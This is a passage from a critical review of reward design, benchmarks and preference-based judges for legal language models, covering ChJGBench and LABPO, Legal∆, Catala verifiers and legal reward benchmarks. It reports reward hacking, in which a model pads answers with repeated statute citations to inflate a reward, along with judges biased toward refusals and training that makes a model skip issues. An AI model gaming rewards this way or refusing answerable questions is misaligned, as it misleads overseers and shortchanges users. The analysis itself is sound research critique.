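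The scoring rules come from a benchmark that Hu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *ChJGBench*, built from 3,462 Chinese judgments issued between 2019 and 2024. About half are civil cases, and the rest are criminal cases and suits against government bodies. A model reads the background and the court's findings of fact, then writes the reasoning and the ruling. Another language model extracts the charges, articles and amounts, and a program scores them. If the model cites a set of articles $P$ and the court cited a set $R$, the score is

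$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|P \cap R|}{|P| + |R|}.$$

For a prison term or a fine, where the model gives $a$ and the court gave $b$, the score is

$$1 - \frac{|a-b|}{\max(a,b)}.$$

The table shows these formulas applied to three models' answers in the gasoline case. The trained model is Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, after the training described below.

| | Court | Qwen3-8B, trained | Qwen3-8B, untrained | DeepSeek-R1 |
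|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | illegal business operations | same (1.00) | same (1.00) | same (1.00) |
| Articles | 225, 67, 72, 73, 76 | 225, 67, 52, 72, 73 (0.80) | 225, 67, 64 (0.50) | 225, 67 (0.57) |
| Prison term | 8 months | 6 months (0.75) | 12 months (0.67) | 18 months (0.44) |
| Fine (yuan) | 20,000 | 20,000 (1.00) | 50,000 (0.40) | 10,000 (0.50) |
| Average | | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.63 |

If one model had written all three answers and the reward were the plain average, GRPO would give the answers advantages of about +1.41, −0.65 and −0.76. Training would then make the model more likely to cite the probation articles and set a moderate fine in similar cases, without any explanation of why the court did so.

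The reward also has the same omissions as the formulas it uses. Article 52 is the legal basis for setting fines, and Hu and colleagues mark it as a correct addition to the court's list, but the formula counts it as an error because the court didn't list it. Without Article 52, the trained model's score for articles would have been 0.89 instead of 0.80. This reward therefore teaches a model to cite what courts usually cite, which is not always all the law that applies.

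Probation is a bigger omission, because ChJGBench's metric for punishment compares only the length of the sentence. A model that sentenced the man to eight months in prison without probation would score 1.00, while one that gave him six months with probation would score 0.75. The defendant would surely prefer the second sentence. Probation affects the numerical scores only through the articles the model cites.

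### Balancing the reasoning and the answer

Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B for comparison, in two stages. They began with SFT on 2.73 million examples drawn from Chinese judicial documents. Each example has a question, an answer and a reasoning trace, the working a model writes out before it answers. DeepSeek-R1 generated the traces. The researchers kept a trace only if the model to be trained could use it to reach the right answer within a limited number of attempts.

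A trace averages 3,922 tokens and an answer 902. Ordinary SFT averages the loss over all tokens, so the answer gets about 19% of the weight, even though most of the benchmark's metrics concern the answer. The researchers' version, JurisCoT-SFT, averages the two parts separately:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\frac{L_t}{|t|} + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{L_a}{|a|}$$

Here $L_t$ and $L_a$ are the total losses on the trace and the answer, and $|t|$ and $|a|$ are their lengths in tokens. With $\lambda = 0.5$, each part gets half the weight. On ChJGBench this version averaged 0.767, compared with 0.740 for ordinary SFT.

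Hu and colleagues attribute the improvement to reducing the extent to which long traces dilute the learning signal from the answer. Their control experiment makes this doubtful. They kept the ordinary average but counted every answer token four times, which gives the answer about 48% of the weight, and that model scored 0.743. With $\lambda = 0.75$, the answer gets 25% of the weight, and the model scored 0.761. If dilution were the main problem, the 48% version should have scored higher. Separate averaging may help instead because it keeps the answer's share of the weight the same in every example, however long the trace. Chance variation between training runs could also explain the difference, since they report only one score for each version.

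### Adding and retiring rewards

The next stage is reinforcement learning with a method called Lifecycle-Aware Backtrackable Policy Optimization (LABPO). It uses GRPO, but the reward changes during training:

$$R(y) = R_{\text{primary}}(y) + \sum_{i=1}^{6} \alpha_i R_i(y)$$

The primary reward is made up of the metrics used in the final evaluation, such as F1, and is always on. The six auxiliary rewards $R_i$ cover things that might help the model during training. Each $\alpha_i$ is 1 while its reward is on and 0 otherwise, and at most one auxiliary reward is on at a time.

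In the order that Hu and colleagues used them, the auxiliary rewards check that

- the reasoning and the answer are in the right tags;
- the answer is valid JSON, a standard data format, with all the required fields;
- the statute citations follow the standard form;
- the language is formal and neutral;
- the cited statutes exist and the model quotes them accurately;
- the cited statutes support the conclusion.

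Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview judges the style and whether the statutes support the conclusion. The other checks rely mostly on fixed rules.

After every 100 training steps, the system measures the model on a development set separate from both the training data and the final test. If the best score has risen by less than 0.0005 over four measurements, the system stops using the current auxiliary reward, returns the model to its best saved version and switches to the next auxiliary reward. Once it has dropped all six, training continues on the primary reward alone. Rerunning the discarded steps can raise the total from 3,000 to as many as 5,400.

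This way, researchers don't have to find the right weight for every reward in advance. The order seems to matter little. Hu and colleagues tried five orders, starting from the untrained Qwen3-8B, and the results ranged only from 0.667 to 0.674.

### What the training achieved

The researchers tested the trained model on ChJGBench, three LawBench tasks and three LegalBench tasks. LawBench, a public benchmark from another team, has 20 tasks on Chinese law, ranging from recalling statutes to giving legal advice. In the last row, a lower figure is better.

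| Test | Qwen3-8B | After SFT | After LABPO | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChJGBench, average | 0.641 | 0.767 | 0.779 | 0.747 (Gemini 3 Pro Preview) |
| LawBench, articles | 0.792 | 0.822 | 0.848 | 0.865 (Qwen3-235B) |
| LawBench, charges | 0.537 | 0.613 | 0.666 | 0.637 (Gemini 3 Pro Preview) |
| LawBench, prison terms | 0.837 | 0.843 | 0.854 | 0.891 (DeepSeek-R1) |
| LegalBench, causality | 0.873 | 0.927 | 0.964 | 0.946 (GPT-5.1) |
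| LegalBench, judicial ethics | 0.596 | 0.627 | 0.688 | 0.836 (GPT-5.1) |
| LegalBench, tax amounts (error) | 8.093 | 3.949 | 1.753 | 0.250 (DeepSeek-R1) |

The other models all date from 2025 or earlier so, as with Lawma, the changes within each row matter more than the rankings.

On ChJGBench, SFT supplied 0.126 of the 0.138 total gain, or 91%. Llama-3.1-8B shows the same pattern, rising from 0.337 to 0.621 with SFT and then to 0.645 with LABPO. When Hu and colleagues skipped SFT and applied LABPO directly to Qwen3-8B, it reached only 0.674. So most of the improvement came from imitating millions of examples, with a small further gain from rewarding the metrics.

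More than half of the gain, 0.072 of 0.138, comes from the score for citing the same articles as the court. That score rose from 0.315 to 0.689, and it has about 19% of the weight in the average because it counts in civil, criminal and administrative cases. The charge was already right nearly every time, and the score for payments in civil cases rose only from 0.708 to 0.724. The average leaves out two of ChJGBench's metrics for administrative cases. One is the amount of money the authority has to pay, on which the best model in the ChJGBench paper scored 0.441.

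The LawBench results are more persuasive because another team chose the tasks and metrics. The average over the three tasks rose from 0.722 to 0.789, about half the gain on ChJGBench, and LABPO accounted for nearly half of this rise. However, all three tasks involve predicting the outcome of a criminal case, which the model was trained to do, so the results don't show how well it would perform on the rest of LawBench.

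LawBench's scoring of prison terms also hides large errors. If the court gave $y$ months and the model gives $\hat{y}$, the score is

$$1 - \frac{|\ln(\hat{y}+1) - \ln(y+1)|}{\ln 216}.$$

Under LawBench's formula, predicting six months for the gasoline seller instead of the correct eight would score 0.95, and predicting eighteen months would score 0.86. ChJGBench gives the same two answers 0.75 and 0.44. A reward based on LawBench's formula would therefore penalize sentencing errors much less.

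On LegalBench, the top score for causality rests on very few questions. All the published scores are consistent with a 55-item test, on which the model would have gone from 48 right answers to 53, one more than GPT-5.1. Even if training corrected five answers and made none wrong, chance alone would produce a split that one-sided about one time in sixteen. The error on tax amounts is the mean squared difference between the logarithms of the model's figure and the correct one. If these are natural logarithms, an error of 1.753 means the model's figure is typically off by a factor of nearly four. That is a great improvement on a factor of 17, but still too inaccurate for filing a tax return.

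Hu and colleagues take the LegalBench scores as evidence that their framework works beyond statutory law. That is a fair claim about the method, but the scores don't show that training on Chinese judgments improved the model's performance on American law, because they also prepared 35,965 training examples for case law. The answers in those examples average 3.5 tokens, about the length of a LegalBench label.

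The researchers also had Gemini 3 Pro Preview compare reasoning traces for helpfulness. It rated the trained model's traces above DeepSeek-R1's in 70% of cases, up from 18% for the untrained model. But the same Gemini model had judged style and consistency during training, so part of this gain may come from the trained model learning to write what Gemini rates highly. Three legally trained annotators checked 500 comparisons, and Gemini agreed with their majority verdict 84% of the time. Hu and colleagues don't report how often the annotators themselves preferred the trained model, which would have been better evidence.

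### More rewards were not better

The researchers ran LABPO with some of its parts removed, always starting from the same SFT model:

| Training after SFT | ChJGBench average |
|---|---|
| None | 0.7667 |
| Primary reward only | 0.7684 |
| Primary and all auxiliary rewards together | 0.7671 |
| Auxiliary rewards retired in turn, no return to the best version | 0.7718 |
| Full LABPO | 0.7786 |

Using all the rewards at once did slightly worse than using the primary reward alone, by 0.0013. Hu and colleagues suggest that the rewards conflict with one another, but a difference this small could be noise, since Hu, Kong and colleagues found that repeated tests of the same model on ChJGBench mostly vary by up to 0.003. It is safer to conclude that adding the six extra rewards together brought no benefit.

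More surprisingly, the primary reward alone, which is the most direct use of a benchmark's metrics as the reward, added only 0.0017 after SFT. One likely reason is that the SFT data already contained millions of answers of the kind the metrics check. Another is that a model's answers on an easy item such as the charge will mostly be the same, so GRPO has few differences in reward to learn from.

Full LABPO beat the primary reward by 0.010, which is probably a real improvement because it exceeds the spread among the five orders. The cause isn't clear, because LABPO repeatedly picks the best saved version of the model and can run for many more steps. Hu and colleagues do not report a fair control, which would give plain GRPO the same number of steps and then keep its best version by development score.

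One experiment directly tested whether a model would exploit an auxiliary reward. It compared plain GRPO with LABPO on part of ChJGBench, using the reward for genuine statutes, which is the share of a model's citations that are real and accurately quoted.

| | After SFT | Plain GRPO | LABPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for genuine statutes | 0.542 | 0.934 | 0.761 |
| Score for the right articles | 0.667 | 0.669 | 0.681 |
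| Citations per answer | 3.18 | 12.46 | 4.27 |
| Mentions of each correct article | 1.21 | 4.87 | 1.48 |

Under plain GRPO, the model learned to cite the same genuine statutes repeatedly. Before this training, about 1.5 of the three citations in an answer were faulty. If the model had kept those faulty citations and only added repeats of genuine ones to reach twelve, the reward would have risen to about 0.88, so padding explains most of the increase. The padding did not lower the primary reward, because the F1 formula counts each article once, however often the model cites it.

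LABPO limited the padding by dropping the auxiliary reward once it stopped helping, but some padding remained. A simpler fix would be to count each statute only once in the auxiliary reward too. LABPO's safeguard works here because padding doesn't raise the development score. If a model learned to exploit the primary metrics themselves, the development score would rise with the reward, and LABPO would not remove the exploit.

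### One team's benchmark, data and training

Eight of the LABPO paper's ten authors also wrote the ChJGBench paper, and both papers appeared in November 2026. The same people therefore chose what counts as a good judgment, collected the training data and selected the model by a development score. This overlap isn't improper, since people who build a benchmark know its subject well. But if their metrics leave out probation, so do the reward, the choice of the best version and the final test, except for its legal reasoning metrics.

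A more practical problem is possible overlap between the training and test data. ChJGBench takes its judgments from China Judgments Online, the official national repository, and the 2.73 million training examples also come from judicial documents. Hu and colleagues state that the training, development and test sets are "strictly disjoint" and that they never used the test set to train or choose a model, but they do not describe how they checked for near-duplicates.

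Two different judgments can share most of an answer. The gasoline seller surrendered nine months after the authorities caught his partners, so a court may well have sentenced the partners separately, on the same facts and under the same articles. If their judgment were in the training data and his in the test, the two sets would share no documents, but the model would have seen the charge and most of the citations during training. Civil courts produce many more such pairs, such as when a lender sues hundreds of borrowers over the same standard contract.

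How much this matters is unknown. The smaller gain on LawBench could mean that overlap or a close match in style helped on ChJGBench, but it could also mean that LawBench's different tasks left less room to improve. Hu, Kong and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out benchmark cases, or closely related ones, in the training data of the models they test. They could search their own model's training data for such cases. They could also test it on judgments issued after they collected that data, since they designed the benchmark's pipeline to be rerun on new cases.

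This weakens the comparison with Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which had only a few examples in the prompt. As with Lawma, it would matter little if the aim were only to build a tool for drafting similar judgments.

### Four other rewards

Four projects from 2025 built rewards from answer keys in other ways.

For Legal∆, Dai, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Legal∆*, used about 7,000 questions from two public datasets, one of Chinese criminal cases and one of questions from China's judicial exam. They reward a correct answer more if the model's reasoning made it surer of that answer:

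$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{correct}} \times \sigma(T\,\Delta Q)$$

$\Delta Q$ is the model's average raw score for the answer's tokens with its reasoning written out, minus the score without it. $T$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. This is meant to discourage reasoning that doesn't contribute to the answer. However, a trace that only states the answer in its last line could raise the model's confidence as much as a good argument.

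Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unilaw-R1*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice questions from the judicial exam. The right answer earns a reward of 0.9, and the right format earns 0.1. A language model also scores the legal reasoning 0, 1 or 2, and a tenth of that score is added to the reward.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025) built LexNum, a benchmark of questions about compensation sums in Chinese labour and traffic cases, in *Legal Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*. One question asks what an employer owes a worker who earned 7,076 yuan a month and was off work for three months after an injury. An older legal model miscalculated 7,076 × 3 as 24,792. The researchers used 2,965 of the questions to train LexPam, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and kept 743 for testing. During training, an exactly right sum earns a reward of 1. Correct formatting and mentions of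 legal elements such as "liability" and "insurance" can each add as much as 0.1.

*Can Group Relative Policy Optimization Improve Thai Legal Reasoning and Question Answering?* (Akarajaradwong, Chaksangchaichot and colleagues, 2025) describes models rewarded for both citing the right sections of law and their written answers. In one version, a small program measured how similar the answer was in meaning to a reference answer. In another, a large LLM judged whether the answer covered the reference and whether it contradicted it. The researchers trained the models on commercial law questions and tested them on NitiBench, which has one set of questions on commercial law and a harder set on tax rulings.

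The table gives scores out of 100 before and after training. The Thai row is for a model called Typhoon2 with the similarity reward.

| Model | Tasks like the training data | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Legal∆, 7B | 61.4 → 71.4 | 76.6 → 78.5 |
| Unilaw-R1 | 29.9 → 35.6 | LawBench 52.3 → 54.2, LexEval 57.8 → 60.6 |
| LexPam | 18.8 → 60.7 | none outside LexNum |
| Typhoon2, Thai law | 59.1 → 77.7 | 33.6 → 35.6 |

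The three projects that also used other tests report much smaller gains on them, and even these may overstate transfer. One of the five tests that Dai and colleagues call out-of-domain uses questions from the judicial exam, as did part of their training data. Cai and colleagues report a larger average gain for Unilaw-R1, 6.6 points, but only 3.8 of those come from training. The rest comes from a test-time procedure in which one language model criticises several draft answers and another revises them. The models they compare it with were tested without this procedure.

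Extra rewards had mixed results. LexPam's base model reached 50.8% with rewards for correct sums and format alone, and 57.4% once the reward also covered legal keywords. Training on easy questions before hard ones raised it to 60.7%. The 14-billion-parameter version of Legal∆ averaged 63.5 over five tasks before training, 70.5 after training without the confidence term and 73.5 with it. *LegalEvolver* (2026) describes a newer system that rewards the right article, charge and prison term, and removing its additional rubric-based rewards lowered the score by less than two points. In these cases, most of the improvement came from rewarding answers that matched the answer key. The Thai researchers, like Hu and colleagues, found that combining rewards can lower scores. On commercial law, one of their models averaged 76.0 with the similarity reward, 75.3 with the judge and 71.8 with both.

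A training run costs about $85 with the similarity reward, compared with $216 with the judge. The similarity reward worked well on commercial law, because answers closer to the reference tended to be better. On the tax questions, Akarajaradwong and colleagues found almost no relation between similarity and quality, since an answer can use the right words and still reach the wrong result. One model trained with this reward covered 72% of the reference answers on commercial law, up from 56%, but its coverage on tax fell from 34% to 25%. Reinforcement learning still generalised better than SFT, which lowered the average score on the tax questions for all three models tested.

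Human evaluation is no safeguard if the raters apply the same criteria as the reward. Zhang and colleagues asked four law students to rate answers to 40 traffic cases. One question was whether an answer covered liability, insurance and compensation, the same elements that the keyword reward had checked for. LexPam still scored only slightly higher on this question than DeepSeek-R1, 4.69 out of 5 against 4.62, and its main advantage was concision. *JPO* (2026) describes a method that rewards a four-step chain from facts to sentence. It acknowledges the same problem with some of its measures and gives priority to outcomes that do not depend on the format.

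### Replacing the answer key with a formal verifier

All of these methods need a right answer for every training case. *Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) proposes checking the legal rules and deductions instead. A language model would translate a statute into a program in an extended version of Catala, a programming language for law. A separate checker that uses no language model would then examine the program. The model would receive full reward if the program is well formed and passes its tests, partial reward if it is well formed but fails them, and no reward otherwise.

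Their simplest example is calculating deadlines in German law. Suppose a letter arrives on 31 January 2026 and starts a one-month period. There is no 31 February, so the Civil Code ends the period on the last day of the month, 28 February. That is a Saturday, so the deadline moves to Monday, 2 March. The checker could prove that no deadline, whatever the date, falls before the event that triggers it, for example, while an answer key could only confirm the date for this one letter.

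Such proofs can miss errors. Heydari and Leowald give two conditions for this example: the deadline must not be earlier than either the triggering event or the date calculated before any weekend adjustment. A program that ignored weekends would satisfy both. The checker could also confirm that the program follows its own rules, but not that those rules match the statute, which the authors call the specification gap. Someone would have to write a test with the correct date to catch the missing weekend rule. The tests come from legal commentaries and worked examples, so the method still needs an answer key, though a smaller one.

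Their description of the checker as a perfect reward signal is therefore too strong. A well-formed program that encodes the wrong rule would earn partial credit, and full credit if the tests missed the error. They plan further checks, such as translating the program back into ordinary language and comparing it with the statute. These would help, but comparing the meaning of two texts requires the kind of judgement that the checker was meant to replace.

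So far this is only a design. Heydari and Leowald say they have not yet benchmarked it against other legal AI systems. Their case rests mainly on mathematics, where training against proof checkers has worked very well, and on early experiments with law. In one of these, GPT-4.1 translated French tax law into Catala code that was syntactically valid 88.8% of the time. That figure does not measure how often the code stated the law correctly.

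The design also suits some legal questions much better than others. For an American constitutional test with five factors, the checker could confirm that an argument covers all five in the right order, but not that it weighs them well. In the gasoline case, it could confirm that an eight-month sentence is within the legal range. A six-month sentence would also pass, so a model trained on this reward alone would not learn to favor the sentence the court chose.

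## Preference data and reward models built from legal benchmarks

An answer key can confirm that a prison term or a sum of compensation is right, but not whether the model found the answer in the documents or guessed it. Lawyers need answers that stay within the evidence, cite real sources, and make clear when the material does not settle the question. A lawyer who files a brief that cites an invented case can face sanctions even if the conclusion was correct.

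Many legal AI systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection of documents and puts the most relevant passages in the prompt. The search often returns passages that are on the right subject but do not answer the question, and the model may then fill the gap with information learned in training. This failure is hard to capture in a formula but easier to recognise when the response is compared with a better one. Some researchers therefore turn legal benchmarks into preference pairs, each consisting of a better and a worse response to the same question.

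### From a question to a preference pair

Suppose a benchmark asks whether someone who missed the deadline for an appeal by a week can still appeal. It supplies a passage, rule 14, which lets the court extend the deadline if the applicant shows a good reason for the delay. Two models answer:

- "Yes, if the court extends the deadline. Under rule 14, the applicant has to show a good reason for the delay."
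- "Yes. Courts allow a two-week grace period as a matter of course, as the Court of Appeal confirmed in *R v Harland*."

The second answer is fluent, but the passage mentions neither a grace period nor that case. Both answers would match an answer key that recorded only "yes", but a preference pair marks the first as better.

If the prompt contains passages about bail and filing fees instead of rule 14, the best response is that the material does not cover whether the court can extend the deadline. The first answer is still correct law, but it becomes the worse response in the pair because nothing in the prompt supports it. Pairs built from one question can therefore teach a model both when to answer and when to abstain.

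*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to Legal RAG Bench, which has 100 expert-written questions on a manual for criminal judges in Victoria, Australia. For each question, the researchers built six sets of ten passages. Three sets include the passage with the answer, and the other three exclude it and everything else on the same topic. Four language models answered every question with each set, producing 2,400 answers. The researchers had presented an earlier version of the paper at ICML, a machine learning conference, as *Building Reward Models for Grounded Legal Reasoning*.

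Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, checked whether each answer attempted the question or abstained. For attempts, it also checked whether the passages supported the answer (faithfulness), whether the conclusion matched the reference answer (correctness), and whether the answer included the essential conditions and exceptions (completeness). If the passages contain the answer to the question, the first check on which two answers differ decides which is better. If the passages do not contain it, abstaining ranks above any attempt. After dropping ties, the researchers had 1,220 pairs, which they called LegalRewardBench (LRB).

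In 957 of these pairs (78%), the preference depends only on whether the model attempted an answer. Another 169 depend on faithfulness, 56 on correctness and 38 on completeness. Training on LRB would therefore mainly teach a model about abstention, and little about law. Only six of LRB's 156 test pairs concern correctness or completeness.

No lawyer checked the labels. When three other models relabelled the answers, the same answer was still preferred in 92% of the pairs, and the preference reversed in about 1%. This suggests that the preferences depend little on the choice of labelling model, though the models could share the same mistakes.

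### What training the judges achieved

Franzone and colleagues tested 14 open models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters as judges, and used DPO to train seven models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. The judges calculate the probability of each answer and pick the more probable one, instead of writing a verdict. An answer's score is usually the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, the same quantity that SFT raises. Each token adds a negative number, so long answers tend to score lower. For example, a typical refusal in LRB has 11 tokens and a typical answer has 94. If every token has a probability of 0.8, the refusal scores about −2.5 and the answer about −21. A judge using this score would therefore usually pick the refusal, whatever the passages contained.

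The researchers dealt with this by dividing the score by the number of tokens and by having a model lengthen the short answers. The table gives the percentage of 280 held-out, length-balanced LRB pairs on which the judge picked the better answer. The general pairs come from ContextualJudgeBench, another team's benchmark of similar pairs outside law.

| Training pairs | Ministral-8B | Gemma 2-2B |
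|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3 | 61.8 |
| Original LRB | 61.9 | 63.6 |
| General | 67.6 | 66.4 |
| Length-balanced LRB | 81.8 | 81.1 |
| General and length-balanced LRB | 84.9 | 81.4 |

The best result is a gain of 25.6 points, but most of it appeared only when the researchers had rewritten the training pairs in the same way as the test pairs. In the rewriting, Ministral-8B replaced each wrong refusal with a confident answer that ignored the passages, and it expanded each correct refusal to two or three sentences. Refusals now appear almost only as the better answer, which changes what the test measures. A judge that favoured every refusal would lose almost no accuracy on these pairs, but it would teach a model to refuse questions it could answer.

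ContextualJudgeBench is a useful check because it includes pairs in which refusing is wrong. On those pairs, the trained Ministral-8B picked the real answer 93% of the time, up from 74%. When refusing was right, it picked the refusal 78% of the time, up from 30%. The judge therefore got better at recognizing when a refusal is right, although its training had included other pairs from the same benchmark. It was still no better than chance at preferring complete answers to incomplete ones, often because it favored the incomplete answer for being shorter.

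The LRB result is also less precise than 280 pairs would suggest. Franzone and colleagues divided the data by question, so these pairs come from only about 20 questions. The best judge got 91.7% of the test pairs right, which implies about 77% on the development pairs that make up the rest of the 280. The development questions may be harder, or the team may not have rewritten the development pairs, since its list of computing costs mentions rewriting only the training and test pairs.

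Two tests of American law show whether the training helped elsewhere. On 500 yes-or-no questions about state housing statutes, Ministral-8B's accuracy rose from 54.2% to 70.4%. Before training, it answered "yes" almost every time, getting all the "yes" questions right but only 0.3% of the "no" questions. After training, it got 61% of the "yes" questions and 74% of the "no" questions right, so its answers now depended on the statute. On 117 bar exam questions, its accuracy rose from 56.4% to 60.7%, a difference of five questions.

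That is decent evidence of transfer for one judge, Ministral-8B. Two larger Qwen models gained less than three points on the housing questions and less than one on the bar exam, so the broader claim that grounding carries over between legal systems depends mostly on Ministral-8B's results. Franzone and colleagues did not test whether their judges can train a model to write better answers.

### How well judges pick the better legal answer

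Huang, Zhou and colleagues (October 2026) released an unrelated benchmark with the same name, *LEGALREWARDBENCH*. It has 1,331 pairs of answers to Chinese legal tasks, from reciting statutes to drafting indictments. About 30 models wrote the answers, and legal annotators wrote a rubric for each task. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored the answers for most tasks, and fixed rules scored the rest. The better answer in a pair had to beat the other by at least 10% and rank in the top half. Five master's students in law then reviewed the pairs, and the team kept only those where the reviewer agreed with the automatic preference.

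The table shows how often five of the judges picked the better answer. Guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | Overall | Knowledge | Understanding | Analysis | Decision | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.9 | 91.8 | 81.4 | 87.0 | 87.5 | 82.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.7 | 93.0 | 78.7 | 88.1 | 73.0 | 81.9 |
| Qwen3-Nemotron-8B-BRRM | 78.3 | 78.4 | 73.5 | 83.2 | 76.5 | 75.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.7 | 76.5 | 68.9 | 80.0 | 76.9 | 70.6 |
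| LegalOne-8B | 74.7 | 83.5 | 65.8 | 80.1 | 73.8 | 54.8 |

Claude and GPT have newer versions now, so these figures probably understate what current models can do. But there may be little room left to measure improvement. In a double-blind check on 5% of the pairs, people agreed only about 80% of the time, so some of Claude's remaining errors may reflect disagreement about the correct label.

Judge models generally did worst on writing and on understanding, which includes extracting timelines and summarising judgments. A serious error in these tasks may be a single missing date in a long document. LegalOne-8B, a model specialised in law, recognised correct legal knowledge well but was barely better than chance at comparing drafts, so doing well at legal questions evidently does not make a model a good judge of legal writing.

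Huang and colleagues conclude that general models are better judges than most specially trained reward models. This comparison partly reflects size, since the trained reward models they tested have at most 8 billion parameters. The best of them, Qwen3-Nemotron-8B-BRRM, scored 2.6 points higher than the general Qwen3-8B, so reward training can help when models are the same size.

The team trained its own judge, with mixed results. The researchers collected about 39,000 pairs, mostly from judicial exams and partly from the data behind Legal∆, and GPT-5.2 chose the best and worst of six answers to each question. Qwen3-8B improved from 75.7% to 79.0% when trained to write out its comparison, but a version trained to output only a score fell to 73.0%. Showing the untrained model the reference answer raised it to 82.3%.

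That makes reference answers look like the cheaper solution, and Claude Opus 4.7 also improved with them, from 86.9% to 91.8%. However, the annotators had used the same reference answers to write the rubrics behind the labels, so some of this gain may come from access to the basis of the marking scheme. A lawyer with a new question also has no reference answer to give the judge.

The researchers also checked whether a better judge leads to better answers. Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each question in samples from LawBench and LexEval, and a judge picked one. The average score was 51.0 with no selection, 54.3 with Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge, and 50.9 with the weakest of ten judges. The judges ranked in almost the same order as on LegalRewardBench, which is good evidence that LegalRewardBench measures something useful for choosing among a few answers. Reinforcement learning would be a harder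 test of the judges.

### Better verdicts that cover fewer issues

In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, Lee, On and colleagues (2026) used rubrics to train the model that writes the answers. They had a language model turn 24,406 Korean civil and administrative judgments into trees of legal issues. In one case, the beneficiaries of an insurance policy claimed 54 million won after the insured person died with a rice cake in their mouth. The insurer owed the money only if the death was a sudden, fortuitous and external accident. The court found the death sudden and fortuitous but did not consider choking proven, so it dismissed the claim.

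If a case has $N$ issues below the final order, an answer earns up to ten points:

$$5o + 2\frac{c}{N} + 3\frac{k}{N}$$

Here $o$ is 1 if the model correctly predicts the court's order and 0 otherwise, $c$ is the number of issues it covers, and $k$ is the number of those it decides as the court did. The researchers trained Gemma-3-4B with GRPO, using this score as the reward, and tested it on 300 other cases. They also tested the model without this training, using a keyword search to add relevant statutes and precedents to the prompt.

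| Average score | Untrained | After GRPO | Untrained, with sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final order (of 5) | 1.82 | 2.61 | 1.99 |
| Issues covered (of 2) | 1.19 | 1.07 | 1.27 |
| Issues decided correctly (of 3) | 1.00 | 1.13 | 1.16 |
| Total | 4.02 | 4.81 | 4.42 |

After training, the model predicted the right order in 52% of cases, up from 36%, but the share of issues it covered fell from about 60% to 54%. The whole gain in the total score comes from better predictions of the order, because the changes in the two issue scores almost cancel out.

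Training reduced coverage even though skipping an issue always loses points. Lee and colleagues' explanation is that deciding an issue wrongly does more damage than skipping it. In their tests, GPT-4.1 decided a main issue correctly 58% of the time when it had skipped all the sub-issues, but only 34% of the time when it had decided some of them wrongly. In a case with four issues, skipping one loses half a point and the right order is worth five, so skipping raises the expected score if it makes the right order more than ten percentage points more likely. A lawyer would usually be worse off skipping an issue, because the other side may raise it in court.

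Weighting coverage more heavily might fix this, but it could also lead a model to list issues without analysing them. Adding sources to the prompt improved all three parts of the score, so combining this step with training, as Lee and colleagues suggest, seems more promising.

The choice of judge matters here too. Two groups of Korean lawyers agreed with each other at a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Alpha with the lawyers was 0.74 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, the judge in the final test, but only 0.40 for Gemma-3-27B, the judge during training. Using a different judge for the test was good practice, but much of the feedback during training may have been wrong.

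### When longer answers break the parser

An older case shows that preference tuning can lower a benchmark score without necessarily making the answers worse. *SaulLM-54B & SaulLM-141B* (Colombo, Pires and colleagues, 2024) describes two legal models trained first on more legal text, then with SFT and finally with DPO. To create the legal preference pairs, a large Mixtral model compared answers to invented legal scenarios on accuracy, relevance and logic. The researchers then tested the models on a version of LegalBench with clearer instructions about the answer format.

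"SaulLM-54B & SaulLM-141B: Scaling Up Domain Adaptation for the Legal Domain" reports that DPO improved the 54-billion-parameter model overall but lowered its score on some interpretation tasks. The paper's breakdown by task is less favourable than that summary, since more tasks got worse than better in two of the five categories. The paper traces the decline on interpretation to the model's wordier output, in which the scoring program often could not find the answer.

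Exact-match scoring, like that used for LegalBench's trademark task, counts a correct label as wrong if an explanation follows it. DPO can therefore make a model's answers more helpful while lowering its score. SFT on one-word labels can do the opposite, raising the score without teaching the model any law.

Colombo and colleagues treat the problem as a limitation of the benchmark. That is partly fair, but the instructions specified a format, and a model that stops following it is less useful to software that reads its output. They do not say how many of the lost points came from parsing. A person could have read a sample of the rejected answers from before and after DPO to distinguish legal errors from formatting errors.

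*PoliLegalLM* (2026), by Huang, Hu and colleagues, describes a Chinese model whose preference pairs are built using task metrics instead of a judge. A metric such as accuracy or F1 is used to find questions that the model still answers badly. In each pair, the reference answer is the preferred response and the model's own answer is the rejected one. The table shows the effect of adding this stage after SFT and further training on legal text.

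| Test | Before preference tuning | After |
|---|---|---|
| LawBench | 60.94 | 60.95 |
| LexEval | 59.53 | 62.15 |
| PoliLegal, the team's own test | 86.85 | 87.35 |

About two thirds of the LexEval gain comes from three tasks on bias, morality and privacy, where the average rose from 50.1 to 63.7. The original model scored 55.8 on these tasks before any legal training, so part of the gain recovered performance lost during earlier legal training. The training loss also rewarded imitating the reference answers, as SFT does, so the experiment cannot show how much the model learned from the contrast between good and bad answers.

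### The circularity problem

A reward model trained on a benchmark's preferences learns the benchmark's mistakes and omissions along with its good judgements. Testing the model on held-out pairs from the same benchmark cannot reveal these flaws, because the held-out pairs share them.

Suppose 10% of a benchmark's labels are wrong in a consistent way. A reward model that has learned all the labels, including the wrong ones, scores 100% on the held-out pairs, while one that always picks the answer an expert would prefer scores 90%. The benchmark ranks the worse reward model first, and a language model trained with that reward model will learn the errors too.

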